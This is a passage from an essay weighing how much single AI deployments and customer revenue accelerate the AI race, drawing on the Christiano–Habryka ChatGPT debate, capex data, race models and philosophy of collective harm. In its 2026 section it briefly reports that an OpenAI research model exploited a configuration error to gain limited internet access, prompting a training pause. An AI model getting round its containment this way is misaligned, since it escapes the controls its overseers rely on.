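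Another commenter doubted the $200–500 billion. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, at two dollars of equipment for each dollar of salary, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a workforce of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. Later figures suggest that the top of Habryka's range was too high. A sponsored Voronoi chart puts the combined 2022 capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $162 billion for all purposes, although capex excludes salaries. A smaller total makes the same $10 billion a larger share, which would push Christiano's figure towards the upper end, but it also makes the $10 billion harder to believe.

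Habryka also worried that two very large companies, Google and Microsoft, had joined the race. He considered them less careful than the independent developers and expected them to make regulation harder to pass. Someone replied that large companies often like regulation, since they can afford to comply and small competitors can't.

### Would human feedback have come anyway?

The two men never agreed on how much of ChatGPT's success to credit to human feedback. Some evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot, which users called Sydney, to its Bing search engine. Sydney was aggressive towards some users. One participant in the discussion guessed that Microsoft had trained it without this kind of human feedback, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that a chatbot made by the next best method could not be a viable product. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly,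 because earlier chatbots made without the technique did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. None of them knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so its behavior is weak evidence either way.

They also disagreed about who would have supplied the technique. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully against it. He wanted examples of teams at other companies that had reached the technique without Christiano's influence, a demand similar to the one the judges made in the coal cases.

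Habryka also complained that people who defended the work as replaceable had told him it was valuable because nobody else would do it. Christiano said he had always expected someone to do it, and that doing it earlier let researchers start sooner on the next problem. His position is consistent as long as he counts the same number of months of speedup when he estimates the benefit to research and the harm from a faster race.

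In a later footnote, Christiano made a wild guess that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is just under four days. He wrote that this was in some sense a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to dismiss it, but he didn't think bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week was a major harm.

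### Does an earlier product mean earlier transformative AI?

A few months later Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a similar argument about a whole company. One option in his published playbook for reducing the risks of AI was for a careful developer to stay among the leaders. A commenter objected that such a developer makes its rivals "feel the heat", and argued that because only Anthropic was close to OpenAI in deployed products, OpenAI could have relied on ChatGPT for longer without it. The commenter put the effect of Anthropic's existence over nine months at two significant product features and timelines shortened by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had probably released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

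Karnofsky had a personal and financial stake in the question. He was married to Anthropic's president and had disclosed a financial interest in both companies, and he later joined Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* mentions. But his stake doesn't determine whether his reasoning is sound. He called it a big leap to conclude that because a product came out some months earlier, transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive earlier by the same number of months.

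He reasoned that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, researchers would have kept training larger models. The companies that mattered most already had the money to work at close to full speed for the few months until GPT-4. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable.

Karnofsky described two ways investment might respond. In the first, once the hype begins, only time limits how fast investors and engineers arrive, so starting the hype three months early brings everything forward by up to three months. In the second, investment depends on how capable the visible systems are, so ChatGPT's release date hardly matters, because GPT-4 comes out on the same day either way. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two.

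The commenter thought three months might even be a minimum, because earlier money and talent compound and AI helps build better AI. Karnofsky didn't see how an event that would almost certainly have happened anyway could bring everything after it forward by more than three months just by coming three months early. He added that a later ChatGPT would have drawn politicians' attention to AI later. If that attention leads to regulation that slows development, it offsets part of the harm from an early surprise.

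He accepted that the objection held in an earlier period. In mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration and had been more negative about the idea of a careful developer at the frontier. He thought a further push of the same kind did much less harm after ChatGPT, although he remained ambivalent.

Reuters' account of the rumour supports the commenter's premise about ChatGPT, since OpenAI does seem to have released it early because of Anthropic. Karnofsky's answer doesn't depend on the premise being false. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in March 2023, each estimate implies that a certain part of the fifteen-week delay would have carried over to AGI or transformative AI:

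| Estimate | Time lost or gained | As a share of fifteen weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, no ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 7–27% |
| Habryka, ChatGPT's effect | 8–16 weeks | 53–107% |
| Commenter, Anthropic's existence | 3–5 months | 87–145% |

The commenter's figure includes other effects of Anthropic, so it is not strictly comparable. Even so, the figures in the lower two rows hold only if investors and engineers respond almost entirely to the date of the first surprise, or if a more hostile race does long-lasting damage. Christiano's figure is easier to believe, provided OpenAI or someone else would have released a similar product within a few months.

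### What Google and Microsoft did

*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said it had held back because the product still had many issues. In 2026 he gave a similar explanation, citing safety concerns and unreliable answers (*Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). Pichai has an obvious reason to describe being late as being careful, but if he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by months, not years.

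Google reacted to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and reassigning several departments to build AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by The Decoder, said that Pichai was directly involved in designing features and that the emergency led to dozens of projects to add generative AI to Google's products. In 2023 the company also merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind (Business Insider, 2024).

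This is stronger evidence about race intensity than anything about dates. By Pichai's account, Google had a product it considered unready, and it hurried to release one after a competitor's success. The rush also caused problems at OpenAI, where two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge.

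Microsoft's investment is much weaker evidence. On 23 January 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was putting $10 billion into OpenAI. The sum matches Habryka's estimate only by coincidence, and the two companies had been negotiating for months before ChatGPT came out. According to GeekWire's report on testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preparations began in April 2022, and the court documents date the negotiations to that summer. Talks were already "advanced" in October, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Fortune reported that documents for investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing the deal, so it closed slightly later than planned. ChatGPT may have improved OpenAI's terms or removed Microsoft's last doubts, but Habryka was right not to base his estimate on this deal. He expected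 most of the money to come from Google's internal budget and the wider industry.

The deal does show how ordinary revenue can act as a signal. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had told staff they must reach $100 million of revenue in 2022 to receive Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. That is up to $100 of investment for each dollar of sales. A customer who paid $1 million was not responsible for $100 million of investment, because Microsoft presumably would still have invested if OpenAI had missed the target by 1%. But an investor who sets a revenue target is treating customers' payments as evidence, and that evidence can lead to an investment far larger than the payments themselves.

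### What spending did afterwards

Analysts often date the boom in data centres to ChatGPT. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* measures from March 2023, a few months after that launch, and finds that the capex of the same five companies has grown by about 70% a year.

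Annual capex totals suggest a slower start. Voronoi's chart gives $448 billion for 2025. If spending grew by about 70% in both 2024 and 2025, the 2023 total was about $155 billion, no more than in 2022. This estimate is rough because the two sources define capex differently. But sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, surged in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It looks as though the companies first moved money into AI from other projects and raised their total budgets a year later. By then they had also seen GPT-4 and its early customers, so the figures can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from the effect of GPT-4's in March 2023.

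Apple saw the same chatbot as its peers, but its spending on property and equipment stayed flat while theirs rose sharply, as RedMonk observed, so the surprise alone did not make a rich technology company build data centres.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best on reasoning problems and that anyone could download. Many investors concluded that strong models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17% on 27 January. The release also gave OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry, since a rival they had underrated was now close behind.

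Spending seemed hardly affected. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $416 billion on capex in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. That growth is close to Epoch AI's trend. The companies could have changed their plans by the third quarter, but year-over-year growth that quarter ranged from about 60% at Amazon to 111% at Meta, CFO Dive reported. Spending was also on trend in the first quarter of 2026, at $156.1 billion for five companies against a projection of $155.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

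This favours Christiano's view that fundamentals matter more than single events, but not conclusively. Fear of a rival and hope of cheaper training may have cancelled each other out, or the companies may have been too committed to their building plans to change them within a year. It also fits Karnofsky's remark that one more surprise did less harm after ChatGPT. Once large companies had decided to spend as fast as they could build, another impressive model gave them little reason to spend more.

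Later surprises seem to have changed what developers worked on and when they released it. Anthropic moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, Reuters reported, and OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic's Claude Code took off in late 2025. When Google's Gemini 3 did well in November 2025, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. According to Goldman, he delayed advertising plans and other projects to put more people on ChatGPT, and promised a new reasoning model within about a week. These changes required no more money, but they shortened the time in which a company could respond to a rival, and safety testing is most at risk during that time.

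### Which deployments act as signals

Investors quickly stop learning from repeated deployments of the same kind. By 2026, they learn nothing when a fiftieth hospital group buys note-taking software, however large the contract. But they would learn a lot from the first regulatory approval of an AI system that prescribes drugs without a doctor, even if the system treated only 200 patients.

Visibility matters more for investors than for rivals. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to programmers since 2020, but it drew far less reaction than ChatGPT because few people outside the field had tried it. An application built on an old model can therefore be a strong signal if it introduces the model to people who had never used one. Rivals can react to much weaker signs. Altman acted on a rumour, and Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, after its chief technology officer studied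 how far the company lagged behind Google in training models and became "very, very worried".

The gap between what people believe and what a system can do is harder to judge from outside. Suppose investors give a triage tool a 30% chance of matching doctors in a trial. If it succeeds, their estimate rises by 70 percentage points, and if it fails, the estimate falls by 30. By the investors' own estimate, the expected change is zero, since 0.3 × 70 equals 0.7 × 30. But a founder whose unpublished tests make her 80% sure of success should expect the investors' estimate to rise by 50 points on average. So a deployment predictably adds hype when its builders have private evidence that it will succeed. Successes also get more publicity than failures, which predictably adds hype to a lesser degree.

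To speed up the race, a surprising deployment must also give someone a reason to react. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business more directly than Apple's phone business. Better medical note-taking software mostly threatens other medical software vendors, who don't train frontier models. But frontier developers compete with one another for software defence customers, so they have a reason to react to a surprise there.

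If a medical launch changed people's plans a hundredth as much as ChatGPT did, Christiano's estimate would imply two to seven hours of acceleration, and Habryka's would imply 13 to 27 hours. The revenue from the hypothetical $10 million hospital contract would add at most 2.4 hours. One hundredth is a guess, probably far too high for another note-taking product and possibly too low for a striking advance in software defence. For an unusual deployment, changing what people believe could easily speed up the race more than the revenue would.

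Builders can limit this effect by publishing what happened to the patients and leaving out boasts about the underlying model, which interest rivals more. Secrecy is less reliable, since rumours of Claude reached OpenAI anyway. If Christiano is right about abrupt catching-up, a capability hidden for two years also causes a larger shock when it comes out. Politicians would have two years less to prepare for it, too.

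## Does rivalry between companies and states fix the pace anyway?

Even if a useful deployment brings its developer some money and impresses a few investors, the builder can argue that the race will run at the same speed. On this view, the United States and China are each going as fast as they can because the other is, and the leading companies are doing the same. If so, one more hospital contract won't change the pace, since no developer was holding back for lack of such contracts.

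*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this argument in mathematical form. A catastrophe would affect every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. Players therefore race however large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the picture behind the argument as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

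The risk of catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision only if its own racing adds nothing to that risk. Suppose a rival will deploy an unready system regardless, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a second developer's racing would raise that to 15%. The second developer faces the 10% whether or not it races, but it has to weigh the additional 5 percentage points against the better chance of winning that racing would give it.

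Even if everyone does race, extra demand has no effect on the pace only if every leading developer already faces a limit that more money can't raise. Wanting to go as fast as possible doesn't create such a limit. A developer that spends every spare dollar on speed because it fears its rivals will spend the next dollar the same way, so rivalry raises the share of revenue that goes into research. If chips are the limit, the builder's argument depends on saturation, not rivalry.

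Rivalry fixes the pace only if each leader is also responding to its rivals and not to its customers, and the two are hard to separate. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, according to The Indian Express (2026). A rival threatens Anthropic largely because it can take those customers away, so more demand gives each company more reason to race.

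Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the period between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three developers compete and 69 months when a rule binds all of them. Most of the extra speed comes from competition for commercial leadership. But Gan assumed that the developers put half their computing into research, then calculated how strong rivalry must be to make them do so. The model therefore doesn't show whether real developers are under that much pressure.

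Customers play no part in the developers' goals in this model, but more computing still brings the date forward. By Gan's formula, one extra percentage point of computing for research saves 0.11 months. The hypothetical $100 million health application raised Anthropic's research budget by at most 0.56%, which is like adding 0.28 of a percentage point to a 50% share. That would save slightly less than a day over the 18 months. Rivalry determines how the developers divide their chips, but customers' money can still affect how many chips they have.

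### How a rival responds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the standard model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of care $s$ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

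Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader that takes care $s$, the runner-up has to cut its own care below $s - \Delta$, so its AI would work with a probability of at most $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1 - e)$. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \quad\text{that is,}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

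The leader therefore sets its care at $\Delta/e$, or takes complete care if its lead is at least as large as $e$.

The table uses invented values, with enmity at 1, the leader's capability at 2.0 and the runner-up's at 1.5. Each row after the first adds 0.1 to a competitor's capability, as extra revenue might. A higher winning score means the first AI arrives sooner.

| Who gets the extra 0.1 | Leader's lead | Chance of disaster | Winning score |
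|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| The leader | 0.6 | 40% | 1.5 |
| The runner-up | 0.4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 50% | 1.6 |
| A third team that stays third | 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |

The leader goes just fast enough to beat a runner-up that takes no care at all, so the runner-up's capability sets the pace. Extra money for the leader therefore makes it more careful but no faster, while extra money for the runner-up makes the leader go faster and take more risk. If the leader's capability were 2.7, it could take complete care and still win, so the runner-up would have no reason to compete. A little more money for the runner-up would then have no effect, while more money for the leader would safely bring the date forward.

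A real leader may not put a windfall into safety testing, especially if it can't tell how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Each team's level of care is then $\mu/(en)$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\mu$ is the top of the range of possible capabilities, $e$ is enmity and $n$ is the number of teams. With $\mu$ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take complete care, while four teams run a 50% risk of disaster. In this case, a hidden windfall for one team doesn't change how much care any team takes, but adding a team does. In their model, the danger is always lowest when teams are this ignorant, which is one more reason to worry about launches that show rivals how they compare.

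Capabilities are fixed in this model, so a team can't respond to a rival by investing more. In the simplest model that allows it, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth 100 and the rival spends $y$, the company's best response is to spend $10\sqrt{y} - y$. When the rival's spending rises from 4 to 9, the company's best response rises from 16 to 21. When the rival's spending rises from 49 to 64, the best response falls from 21 to 16, and once the rival spends 100, the company should spend nothing. When the rival spends about 25, a small change in its spending barely affects the best response. Economists have found both increases and decreases in models of patent races. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites one study in which a monopolist outspends its rivals to keep them out, and another in which companies that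 fall behind sometimes invest to catch up.

### Is it really a race?

Many people are trying to build AI fast. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that this doesn't make it a race in the sense that matters, where going fast is each side's best selfish move. People can compete hard and still be mistaken about what they stand to gain. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the race to excuse harming others by moving fast, and to give up on coordination because they assume that everyone else is bound to keep going.

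Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two firms do best to race. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum, while safety advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, both firms face a risk of disaster, which tends to grow with the gap. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm wants to change on its own). If it is high, the firms pace themselves without government intervention. For risks in between, either outcome is stable. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances faster and firms are more patient, and harder when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while.

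*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a numerical game with the same three ranges. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is 70%, a developer with a safe rival expects 59 points from being safe and about 36 from being unsafe. With an unsafe rival, it expects about 5 points from being safe and 20 from being unsafe, so each does best by matching the other. Below a maximum risk of about 52% both end up unsafe, and above 92% both end up safe. In the middle range, a developer's choice depends on what it believes its rival will do. The thresholds come from the points in the game, so they can't show which range real developers are in.

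In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that the United States and China are in a race, because they see no finish line and think leads don't last. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines, and that AI that improves itself might make a lead last, though they expect diminishing returns. If knowledge does leak this fast, extra revenue for an American leader also makes Chinese models arrive sooner. A deployment then widens the gap between countries less, and speeds up the race more, than one would guess from the leader's finances.

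Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that a few people got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but every developed country ended up with all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thought AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if a system reached some threshold and then improved itself enormously within days. Nobody would then have time to check that it still did what its makers wanted, so the winner would probably lose too. He complained that people treat AI as ordinary technology when someone raises safety and as a race to the death when someone proposes a delay. He wrote before GPT-5 and was sceptical that AI would improve itself this way, but developers now worry about it enough to change their plans.

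The best reply to these critics is that a lead can be valuable at every moment, even if the race never ends. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made a more careful point, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

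In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, McGuire is describing a small $\Delta$, and he may well be right. A small gap gives each side good reason to care about its position, but it doesn't show that either side is unable to speed up or slow down, and it is dangerous to assume that it does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

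### What the companies did in 2026

In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, tightened security and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days for the pause. Axios and Reuters also reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and, in September, shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

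On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The company's October prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft. This may be the same delay.

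The $100 million application could save Anthropic at most about one day in a year. An 11-day pause is about eleven times as long, and six weeks is about forty times as long. Decisions inside a few companies can therefore change the pace far more than any single deployment. That supports the view that one deployment has a small effect, but it contradicts the claim that nobody can change the pace.

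The pauses may have delayed progress by less than their length suggests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and will make up some of the delay, though the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. In Gan's model, a developer that halves its research share takes only 22.1 months instead of 18, because it does its later work with more chips.

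Many people in the industry say they want a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a July open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing frontier AI. Amodei followed with an essay in September, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on one Saturday the four biggest developers had endorsed slowing down. Critics suspect that government intervention would mostly protect the leading companies.

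A company gives up less by endorsing a slowdown than by slowing down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading start-ups could slow its own models at any time. The start-ups' proposals, however, depend on others joining in. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common standards. Amodei wrote that only a law would ensure widespread compliance. Gan's model partly supports both companies' position. In the model, when one developer adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

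### What governments did

President Trump has promised to oppose "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's word for AI in general, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. It carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for hiring external auditors, setting minimum internal controls and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the dates concerns the pace of development. The cloud companies plan to spend even more in 2027, which also suggests that they don't expect anyone to slow them down.

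The United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in Washington in September, according to China's Foreign Ministry as cited in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

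As of early December 2026, neither government had limited how fast anyone develops AI, and Washington had said it didn't want to. This is good evidence that states won't slow the race next year.

### Treating "it will happen anyway" as a forecast

A builder who says the race will go on at the same pace is predicting what a few executives and officials will decide. She should make that prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. In the summer of 2026, she might have said that no leading developer would postpone a major training run by more than a month unless a government forced it to. By the end of November, that prediction had proved false. A forecast for 2027 could state whether Anthropic will start pre-training in January or extend the delay, as Amodei has said it will if security hasn't improved enough. It could also state whether rivals will use the delay to pull ahead or announce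 delays of their own, and whether Congress will pass a law that binds all of them.

The forecast that nobody can slow down can also help make itself true. If real developers are in the middle range, where pacing and racing are both stable, each one slows only if it expects the others to, so a general belief that nobody can slow removes the reason to try. Ministers and heads of rival companies have the most reason to check the claim before making it, because they have a lot of influence on that belief, whereas a triage vendor who repeats the claim in a grant application has almost none.

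The claim about rivalry leaves out customers, who affect how much a developer loses by pausing. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so each week of delay risks driving away those who want the newest model. A delay would lose less business from a hospital that is content with last year's model than from one that switches to whichever developer tops the rankings. The founder of the triage tool can help reduce the loss by building the tool to work well on an older model and telling the developer that her customers don't need the next one early.

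## One deployment or the whole category?

One $10 million hospital contract speeds up Anthropic by at most 2.4 hours a year, and a thousand of them together by about three months. Because of diminishing returns, the thousandth contract speeds it up slightly less than the first, by about two hours. Each of the thousand hospital networks can still truthfully say that its own contract hardly matters, and almost any of Anthropic's customers could say the same. Yet customers' fees covered nearly all of the company's operating costs in the first half of 2026.

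The total effect of a category of deployments can be larger than the sum of the individual effects. If one vendor of note-taking software closes, rivals replace most of its sales, but if every vendor closes, no rivals are left. In the earlier example, the developers lose only 15% of a vendor's fees when it closes alone. If all the vendors close, hospitals still spend 40% of the money on other AI products, and the developers lose 60%.

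Suppose a hundred vendors each bring in $10 million. Each one speeds up the developer by about 22 minutes a year, which adds up to a day and a half. But closing all of them at once would slow the developer by about six days, four times as much. The lost benefit grows by the same factor, because hospitals lose a quarter of a vendor's notes if it closes alone and all of them if every vendor closes. In this example, the ratio of benefit to race effect is therefore the same for the whole category as for one vendor, but 22 minutes is the wrong number for anyone whose decision affects all the vendors.

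### Harms too small to notice

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished several arguments that a single act hardly counts. One is "if I don't do it, someone else will", and another is that the act makes little difference. These correspond roughly to replaceability and small share.

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells one of Glover's examples. Bandits raid a village, and each eats one tribesman's lunch. The next week they have qualms, until they notice that each lunch has 100 beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. Each bandit then takes a single bean from every plate. The village goes as hungry as before, though no bandit has taken more than one bean from anyone. Glover's answer was the Principle of Divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists among the essay's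 key points. Under it, if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

Building on Glover's work, Parfit (1984) described five mistakes in moral mathematics in *Reasons and Persons*. Two of them are ignoring very small effects, and ignoring imperceptible ones, when they fall on very many people. In one of his cases, a thousand torturers each have their own victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each torturer still causes a thousand turns and each victim still receives a thousand, so the pain is the same, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that they had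 stopped doing wrong.

He offered two explanations. The first adds up the tiny amounts of pain that each torturer causes. Under the second, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In 1984 he preferred the second because he considered it less controversial. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that it doesn't explain which acts belong to the set. If a torturer's turn of the dial makes no difference, he can say that it isn't one of the acts that cause the harm.

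By then Parfit had changed his mind. *What We Together Do*, a rough draft (Parfit 1988), argues that the effects of single acts are enough to judge them by. Parfit imagined a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a holiday, when lightning has already half-primed the machines. The nephew does the same thing to the victims whether lightning or other torturers primed the machines, so Parfit thought the objection to his act was the same. Likewise, a hospital contract brings the next model forward by the same number of minutes whether the rest of the developer's money comes from other hospitals or from advertisers. On this view, belonging to a category adds no blame, but thinking about the category is useful because it makes people count minutes they would otherwise round down to zero.

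Small chances add up in the same way. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If 100 reactors each have 1,000 parts (the numbers are invented), and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the engineers run that risk 100,000 times a day and should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

Another of Parfit's cases resembles saturation. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will take it to thirsty men in the desert. The cart is then full, so someone who arrives late with another pint has no reason to add it. A customer who pays a developer that can't get more chips is in a similar position, except that the developer can keep the money and spend it on chips later.

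### Orders that come in lumps

A developer leases computing power a whole site at a time, so most contracts probably don't change how much it leases. A vendor may conclude that hers doesn't either.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, answered this kind of argument with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many others have bought chickens therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to be raised, which is an expected effect of one chicken. If the crate held 100 chickens, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the expected effect would still be one, so the customer doesn't need to know the size of the crate.

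Anthropic's real figures allow a rough version of this for computing power. The company expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, which is about 50 megawatts per billion dollars. Suppose its planners order another 50-megawatt site each time expected yearly revenue passes a multiple of $1 billion. A contract worth $10 million a year covers 1% of the distance between two multiples, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a site, and its expected effect is half a megawatt. If the planners instead order a 200-megawatt site for every $4 billion, the chance is 1 in 400 and the expected effect is still half a megawatt.

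Kagan added the correction that only the day's total counts, so the purchase that triggers a crate isn't special. If customers buy exactly 50 chickens, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by not buying. If they buy 67, none of them could have, since 66 purchases would also have led to two crates.

Similarly, if Anthropic expects $68.4 billion of revenue, no single $10 million contract makes a difference. If it expects $68.005 billion, losing any one such contract would cancel a site. Each of the roughly 250 customers paying at least $10 million could then correctly say that the site depended on them. Adding up their claims gives 250 sites when only one was at stake, the kind of over-attribution Christiano objected to in the ChatGPT dispute.

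### Slack in the system

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Kagan's customer usually knows too much for this reasoning to work. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

If the chance of triggering those 5,000 extra shirts were 1 in 5,000, buying a shirt would add one printed shirt in expectation. But the chance is far lower for a buyer who knows Richard's sales history. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500 (a guess that fits his history), the chance that one purchase takes the total from 18,000 to 18,001 is about 1 in 80 billion. Budolfson stresses that the slack can be small as long as people can rely on it. He thinks wasted meat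 and other inefficiencies provide reliable slack in real supply chains, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is much closer to zero than to the average effect.

Kagan had accepted the principle. He wrote that a shopper who knew for certain that the day's total would be 67 would cause no extra suffering, so consequentialists would have no objection to the purchase. The disagreement is over how often people are in that position.

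The philosopher Richard Chappell gave a different reply in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2020). The slack that excuses one person also excuses a group too small to use it up. Chappell's typical buyer could bring 2,000 friends and still change nothing, but 4,000 friends would probably lead to a larger print run. A vendor would therefore need to work out how much extra revenue would make a developer order more chips. If the answer is $5 billion, the slack excuses both one hospital and a $1 billion category of hospital software, but not $20 billion of coding tools.

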